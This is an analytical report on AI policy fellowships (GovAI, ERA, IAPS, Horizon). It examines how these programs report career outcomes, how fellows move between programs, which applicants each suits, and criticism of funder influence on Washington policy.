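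Horizon's change of definition also makes its own figures hard to compare over time. In its 2025 call, Horizon reported that 100% of alumni had gone into full-time policy and public service positions or graduate programs. In its 2027 call, it left out graduate programs and reported over 90%, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that results got worse.

The programs also measure outcomes at different times. GovAI looks at people a year after a three-month program, by which time they have had to find a job and keep working in the field. Horizon doesn't say how long after the fellowship it counts. Its fellows have usually spent a year in a policy job by the time they finish, so many can remain in the field by staying where they are or moving to a similar office.

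Retention rates can also depend on fellows' previous experience. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists a former senior civilian official in the US Army department and a second-year undergraduate. At least three of the others came from AI policy jobs, at the UK AI Security Institute, an Australian government department and a Brussels think tank. A program that admits many people who already work in AI policy can report a high retention rate even if they all return to their old jobs.

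ERA and IAPS publish no rate, which avoids the problem but gives a funder even less information. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* names 27 of more than 200 fellows, along with their employers. ERA chose those 27 because they work on AI risk.

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, interviewed several current and former Horizon fellows, who all said the program had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service. Founders Pledge still judged it too early to be confident about the effect on careers, rightly, because the evidence was a few interviews with people the program had paid. The evidence for other programs is little better. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, a review of how these programs evaluate themselves, puts total spending on them at $70 million or more and concludes that nobody can yet say much about their impact.

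### One career, several fellowships

Many people do more than one of these programs. IAPS's biographies of its 2026 fellows give a rough idea of how many, though the number depends on what counts as a fellowship.

Two of the 28 had clearly done a fellowship in AI governance. Calvin Duff, who spent a decade in the British Foreign Office, had just finished a Winter Fellowship at GovAI, and Jonathan Iwry had been a summer fellow at the Institute for Law & AI. Three more had been in AI safety research programs: Severin Field and Kristina Kempkey at MATS, and Maximus Rafla at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. A looser definition could also include Michelle Parker, who holds a think-tank fellowship in AI and national security, and Fabio Garcia, a Marine Corps pilot who did a military fellowship on applying AI.

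| What counts as an earlier fellowship | Fellows | Share of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI's only | 1 | 4% |
| Any in AI governance | 2 | 7% |
| AI governance or AI safety research programs | 5 | 18% |
| Any fellowship concerned with AI | 7 | 25% |

The middle count of five seems the most useful, because those programs recruit from much the same pool and prepare people for overlapping jobs. It may be too low, since fellows can leave things out of a one-paragraph biography. It also covers only what people did before IAPS. In *Where do AI safety fellows go*, Christopher Clay found that 29.8% of ERA's fellows had done another fellowship before or after.

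People move between these and similar programs. In IAPS's 2024 cohort, Jamie Bernardi had already been a GovAI fellow, Vinay Hiremath went on to a position at GovAI, and Christian Chung planned to join a fellowship at RAND. ERA names 27 alumni and lists four of them at GovAI and one at IAPS. Two of ERA's current research managers have been GovAI fellows, and one of them still is.

A second fellowship can help someone who has written a paper in London but knows nobody in Washington, and an employer may trust the judgment of two supervisors more than that of one. But programs that admit one applicant in 200 have many applicants who have never had a fellowship, and each returning fellow takes a place that could have gone to one of them. The second fellowship therefore has to add a good deal to be justified.

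Some fellows move between programs, so the programs' results also overlap. Claire Dennis was an ERA fellow in 2023, then a Research Scholar at GovAI, and now works on AI governance at Microsoft. ERA features her among its successes. GovAI lists Microsoft among the places its scholars went in 2025, and may well be referring to her. Both organisations are entitled to mention her, but a funder who added up their alumni would count her twice. If two programs each reported 60 alumni in the field and 15 of them had attended both, the combined total would be 120, although only 105 people would be in the field.

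Better record-keeping could remove the duplicate names, but dividing the credit is harder. If IAPS admits a fellow only because of her time at GovAI, and a ministry hires her only because of her time at IAPS, she would not have the job if either program had not existed. Each program therefore has a counterfactual effect of one career, and the effects add up to two careers although only one exists. If either fellowship alone would have got her the job, removing one changes nothing, so each has an effect of zero even though she needed at least one. A funder of all four organisations, such as Coefficient Giving, would do better to assess what the whole series of programs achieves for each person who passes through it. The programs could help by reporting separately on fellows who had never done another fellowship.

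### Which program suits which applicant

GovAI's Research Track is a good first choice for applicants who have their own research question and some sign that they can answer it. ERA is a better fit if the question is technical or the applicant has little research experience, since it has accepted undergraduates based on their project work. GovAI's London fellowship and ERA both sponsor visas, so they are the realistic choices for foreign applicants who want to work in person.

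IAPS suits a professional who is changing fields and would rather join an expert's project than design one. It's the only one of the four that offers remote work as a standard option, although ERA sometimes allows it. GovAI and IAPS both have applied tracks for people with skills in operations, events or communications, who may choose between the two based on which partner organisations they want to meet.

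Horizon is the obvious choice for an expert who can already work in the United States and wants a government job, especially one who can't leave a salaried job for a fellowship that pays for only twelve weeks. It is less useful to a recent graduate hoping to work in Congress, because it places junior fellows only at think tanks. Experienced policy professionals who don't want to wait until summer can try Horizon's AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places people in the executive branch as soon as possible. Horizon also runs a part-time, virtual Career Accelerator from September to May for people such as professors who want to do policy projects alongside their research, or mid-career professionals who need money and contacts while they change fields (Horizon, 2026).

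GovAI's winter fellowship and ERA's both start on 18 January 2027, and IAPS's starts before either ends, so nobody can complete two of the three that season. GovAI planned to decide in October, while Horizon expected to make most offers by the end of November and IAPS expected to finish selecting fellows by early December. A successful GovAI applicant may therefore have to accept or decline before hearing from the other two. Horizon is the easiest to combine with another program, because its training is remote and part-time and most placements start in the summer. A fellow who can manage the workload could spend the winter at GovAI or ERA and start work in a federal agency a few months later.

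## Whether the programs shape the field's views and membership

Horizon has drawn much of the public criticism of AI policy fellowships. Some critics say its fellows steer Washington towards remote dangers such as human extinction from AI, while others complain that many of the fellows hardly care about extinction. None of these critics had a survey of fellows' opinions, so they argued from donors, job titles and conversations. Their charges are easier to judge after separating the ways a program could influence opinion.

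### Four routes of influence

A program can affect opinion in the field through whom it selects, what its seminars and supervisors teach, whom its network hires, and what its funder will renew. In a hypothetical example, 30% of applicants consider extinction the most important risk from AI, compared with 50% of admitted fellows, 60% of fellows on their last day, and 75% of those who then find jobs in the field. Selection would account for 20 points of the rise, the program for 10, and hiring for 15. A program could get real figures by asking the same few questions at each stage. It should also ask the applicants it narrowly rejected, because news about AI can change people's minds over twelve weeks whether or not they are in a fellowship.

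Selection starts with who applies, which depends partly on how a program describes itself and where it advertises. GovAI asks for people who want to work on AI's lasting implications, a phrase broad enough to cover unemployment, war and concentrated power as well as extinction. Still, someone mainly concerned about a biased hiring tool already in use might conclude that the fellowship isn't meant for them. Effective altruism's opportunities board lists Horizon's fellowship under global catastrophic risks, but Horizon also advertised its latest round on an ordinary Rutgers University job board.

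Once fellows arrive, supervisors can influence what they study, even on GovAI's Research Track, where fellows choose their own topics. IAPS has more direct control because it normally assigns the projects. Comparing the topics fellows proposed in their applications with the papers they wrote would show how far supervisors redirect them. Changes of opinion are harder to interpret, because twelve weeks of reading ought to change some minds. It would be stronger evidence of supervisors' influence if fellows with worried supervisors and fellows with sceptical ones changed their views in opposite directions.

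GovAI's alumni have gone to employers that disagree sharply with one another, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the power of large AI companies, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. The network therefore doesn't exclude everyone who dissents. But GovAI gives no counts, and the list would look the same with one person at AI Now and twenty at Anthropic. Even with counts, finding out whether fellows' views affected their job prospects would require comparing the number of offers received by fellows whose work was equally good but whose views differed.

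The funder's influence is the hardest to observe. Most of GovAI's money from Coefficient Giving is general support, so the funder isn't paying for particular conclusions, but a program may avoid anything it thinks would endanger the next grant. The best evidence would be what happened to grants after a program's staff publicly disagreed with the funder. This pressure doesn't necessarily favour alarm about AI. One complaint from inside the AI safety community is that the funder avoids people who might embarrass it, including some who founded the field. The Next Web reported that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said effective altruism's name "definitely has a lot of baggage at this point".

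Programs may soon find it easier to risk offending Coefficient Giving, because other funders are expected to grow faster. Coefficient Giving gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025, nearly seven times as much as Longview Philanthropy, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. For 2026, the bulletin forecast $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, less than three times the $350 million it forecast from Longview. It also forecast $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in 2025, though a program that took that money would have a different conflict of interest.

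### The Politico report on Horizon

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), a Politico article from October 2023, reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. Three senators who led work on AI legislation for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license AI companies, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Critics told Bordelon that the network was drawing attention away from harms AI already causes, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy.

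Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued more specifically that worrying mainly about catastrophes from the most advanced models could lead lawmakers to require a licence to develop them. Only a few companies could meet the conditions, so the licence would protect them from competitors. Those companies would include OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had financial and personal links to Open Philanthropy or Moskovitz. By this argument, a fellow who sincerely feared a catastrophe could still help to entrench a monopoly.

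Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden the richest companies and spare start-ups and independent researchers, who build less dangerous systems. He and Raji may both be right, because a start-up with a small model would need no licence until it tried to compete with OpenAI. The big companies' protection would depend on where Congress set the threshold and how much compliance cost. OpenAI's Sam Altman had urged Congress to adopt licensing, while Anthropic's Jack Clark opposed it.

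The evidence that fellows promoted licensing is weak. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether its fellow worked on the plan. In the clearest case of lobbying in Bordelon's article, Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, said he had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff. RAND also received money from Open Philanthropy, so the case supports the charge against the donor better than the charge against the fellowship. According to their offices, one fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research, and another, in Senator Todd Young's office, had little to do with AI policy.

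Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected on principle to congressional fellows working on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. Moskovitz answered the financial side of this objection by pledging to put any returns from his Anthropic investment into philanthropy. The pledge doesn't fully meet the objection, because Open Philanthropy openly had views on AI policy whether or not it stood to profit. Horizon and Open Philanthropy both pointed out that other nonprofits, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also fund fellows in Congress. Stretton's rule, applied strictly, might exclude some of those fellows too. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure of fellows' backing, which would burden the programs very little.

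### Who founded Horizon, and who chose its fellows

Bordelon wrote that Open Philanthropy "effectively created" Horizon in 2022. Levine said Horizon's founders began the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until they had their own legal entity to pay salaries. Even during that period, he said, Open Philanthropy had no active role in screening, training or placing fellows. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, gave a similar account in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate the project because he had no experience of running a nonprofit, but that he ran it independently.

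These accounts agree on most of the facts, but how much the donor affected who was chosen is still disputed. Open Philanthropy supplied the money and the first legal home, and Zwetsloot had the idea and managed the program. In a document last updated in August 2022, which Bordelon found, Open Philanthropy described the fellowship as open to people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks" and in the long-term effects of technology. In the same document, it praised ideological diversity and said candidates need not hold any particular worldview. Horizon later dropped the wording about shared interests, and both organisations denied screening for beliefs about long-term risk. Levine's denial may be accurate, but a donor can still influence who applies by describing whom it wants, without reading any applications.

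Zwetsloot also told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon teaches no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want to influence specific policy outcomes. He described Open Philanthropy as one of several funders. But Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit. The refusal policy is worth having, but it can't do much to limit the influence of a main donor whose preferences are well known.

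The charge became cruder as others repeated it. Four days after the Politico article, Lazzaro wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence" (*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, 2023). Lazzaro's summary did not name Horizon or include either organisation's reply.

The network soon met strong opposition, whatever influence it had. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a later Politico article, describes a campaign led by IBM and Meta and supported by the chipmaker Nvidia and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Representative Ted Lieu, who had once called himself "freaked out" by advanced AI, now said he would need evidence of a specific threat before legislating.

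Fellows can still matter a lot to a single office, because Congress has so few specialists of its own. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and Moran (2026) argues for rebuilding it in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*. He notes that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, or about 360 in all. Irwin (2026) reports in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign…* that, as of October 2026, no member of the House appeared to employ a personal staffer who worked only on AI. An office whose only AI specialist is a fellow has nobody else to check that fellow's advice. Permanent staff would reduce this dependence, and Zwetsloot has said he hopes programs like his will one day be unnecessary.

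### Criticism from the right and from effective altruists

On 6 November 2025, the conservative Washington Examiner published Robert Schmad's investigation of Horizon, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. It focuses on export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China and which many effective altruists support. One fellow had supported such controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that administers them. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for top chips. His office didn't say whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

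The timing alone is poor evidence, because offices choose their fellows. A senator who already wants to restrict chip sales has good reason to pick a fellow who knows about chips, and Schmad acknowledges that national security hawks also favour export controls. Horizon knows which offices wanted a fellow but failed to match with one, so researchers could run a better test by comparing those offices' later bills with the bills of similar offices that got one.

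Schmad counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which makes a partisan scheme unlikely. Horizon replied that its fellows span the ideological spectrum and that host organisations decide what they work on. A source close to Horizon said some fellows are sceptical of effective altruism, and some have published essays against its more apocalyptic claims.

Political hostility to the movement has since grown. Roytburg (2025) reported that David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist donors. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" in September 2026. That same month, Crozier (2026) extended the Washington Examiner's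 criticism to other groups that warn about AI in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. These attacks may affect the fellowships even where they don't mention them, since a known link to the movement could now keep a fellow out of a job in a federal agency. Horizon also has visible ties on the right. In August 2026 it ran a three-day careers workshop with the Foundation for American Innovation, and Harvard advertised the workshop to students and alumni (*AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop*, 2026).

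Some effective altruists have the opposite worry. In *Samin's Shortform* on the EA Forum, Samin warned that many people had not yet realised that Horizon's people are "not x-risk-pilled", meaning not convinced that existential risk from AI is a priority. He later added that others had told him of different experiences with a minority of them. One commenter replied that Horizon had never claimed to share this priority, and that secretly acting on it would be deceitful. The commenter argued that donors who care about existential risk should care more about whether general expertise in technology policy tends to reduce that risk. Michael Dickens, who had reviewed Horizon about a year earlier, put the chance that it does net harm at 55%.

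The discussion on the forum LessWrong, titled *Horizon Institute for Public Service is not x-risk-pilled*, added little firm evidence. One commenter had met one fellow who didn't care about existential risk, and another thought some fellows were working against efforts to reduce it. Dickens called Horizon opaque and said it hadn't answered his questions. The complaint still counts somewhat against the Politico charge, because people who would welcome a program that selected for worry about extinction have looked at Horizon and don't think it is one. Horizon may also have changed since its first cohort, recruited while the 2022 wording was still in use.

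### How much of this applies to GovAI

GovAI doesn't place its seasonal fellows in government offices, so the objection to outside funders paying salaries in Congress mostly doesn't apply to them. GovAI lists the US Senate among the places its alumni went in 2025, but an office that hires an alumnus makes that choice itself and can pay the salary.

Some of GovAI's other arrangements are more like Horizon's, notably its secondments of Research Scholars to a British ministry and its part-time Washington fellowship for congressional staff. A staffer who drafts AI bills while drawing a GovAI salary raises much the same conflict of interest as a Horizon fellow. Skaggs's remedy would suit these cases well. GovAI could publish the names, hosts, topics and source of pay of everyone who holds a government job and a GovAI position at the same time.

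The charge of narrowing the debate also applies to GovAI, perhaps more directly than to Horizon, because research fellowships exist to produce ideas. Bordelon wrote that researchers linked to effective altruism largely dominated British efforts to regulate advanced AI, though he gave no count. GovAI lets fellows choose their own topics, but this guards against narrowing the debate only if people with different concerns apply and get in. Counting fellows' topics by cohort would show whether they do.

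### Academic studies of field-building

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, is the closest academic study of this question. An epistemic culture is a community's habits for producing knowledge and deciding what to believe. The study traces how ideas about effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety spread through career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes it as an ethnography, a study based on close observation of a community. According to the 2026 paper's account, close networks and shared jargon gave a small group outsized influence on policy, while heavy reliance on trust and reputation risked an intellectual monoculture.

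Career advice is the topic in the study closest to fellowships. The method is good for finding how ideas travel, but it can't measure how many people changed their minds or what they would have believed otherwise. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to explore parallel communities in depth, including those that work on AI's present harms, so their study can't show whether AI safety is more uniform than those communities, which may also have close networks and jargon. The study appeared in the journal First Monday, in a special issue on AI and power. In their introduction to the issue, which Hendrix (2024) quotes in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the editors argue that wealthy industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish.

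More recently, *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) repeats the criticism that ties to effective altruism made AI safety ideologically uniform and excluded other perspectives, but adds that the field has since widened to include technical AI governance and the safety of whole systems. ERA's stream in technical AI governance is one sign of this. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) still describes effective altruism as heavily influencing the direction of AI safety.

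Fellowships could widen the field or help keep it insular. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual community outside universities, and may have lost some of academia's strengths. GovAI itself left Oxford in 2021. Its fellows can finish with a white paper or an op-ed that has not been anonymously peer reviewed, and most of the colleagues who criticise their drafts have come through the same selection process.

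### Who gets in

The most detailed demographic figures are for effective altruists rather than fellows. Nolan and Forlini cite a 2024 survey in which 68.8% of respondents were male, 75% were white and about 70% leaned left politically, with an average age of 32.4. Applying these percentages to GovAI would be a mistake, because effective altruism has almost certainly not grown as fast as GovAI's applications, so most applicants probably now come from outside it. A program that took half its fellows from a pool like the survey's and half from a pool with equal numbers of men and women would be about 59% male.

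Evidence on the programs' own fellows is less complete. In 2023, most of Horizon's fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, and one worked on space, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. ERA's and IAPS's fellows come from a range of countries and careers. This evidence suggests some variety of discipline and nationality, but it doesn't show the share of women in any cohort or how many fellows came through effective altruism.

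GovAI's and ERA's fellowships require people to live near an office for up to twelve weeks, which is difficult for anyone with young children or a job they can't leave. GovAI's Washington fellowship and Horizon's also exclude foreigners without the right to work in the United States, who therefore can't use them to build contacts in American policy. This restriction matters less than it seems to for government jobs, since most federal posts require citizenship anyway, but it also denies these foreigners a route into Washington's think tanks.

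GovAI has done most for foreign applicants to London, where it sponsors visas. The pay makes the fellowship possible for a graduate without savings, but it helps much less with a mortgage or the risk of having no job when the twelve weeks end. The rise in mid-career applicants that GovAI noticed in 2024 may therefore not have produced a similar rise in mid-career fellows. The part-time option in Washington directly addresses these financial obstacles, but GovAI offers it only in some cases.

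GovAI has also piloted a mentorship program for women. Mentoring could bring in more or stronger applications from women, but it would do little if women were dropping out at a later stage. GovAI could check this by comparing women's share of applicants with their share of those who pass the abstract reasoning test, pass the work test and receive offers. The same comparison by nationality, age and previous career would show whether the form and the twenty-minute test, which account for nearly all rejections, remove some groups more often than others.
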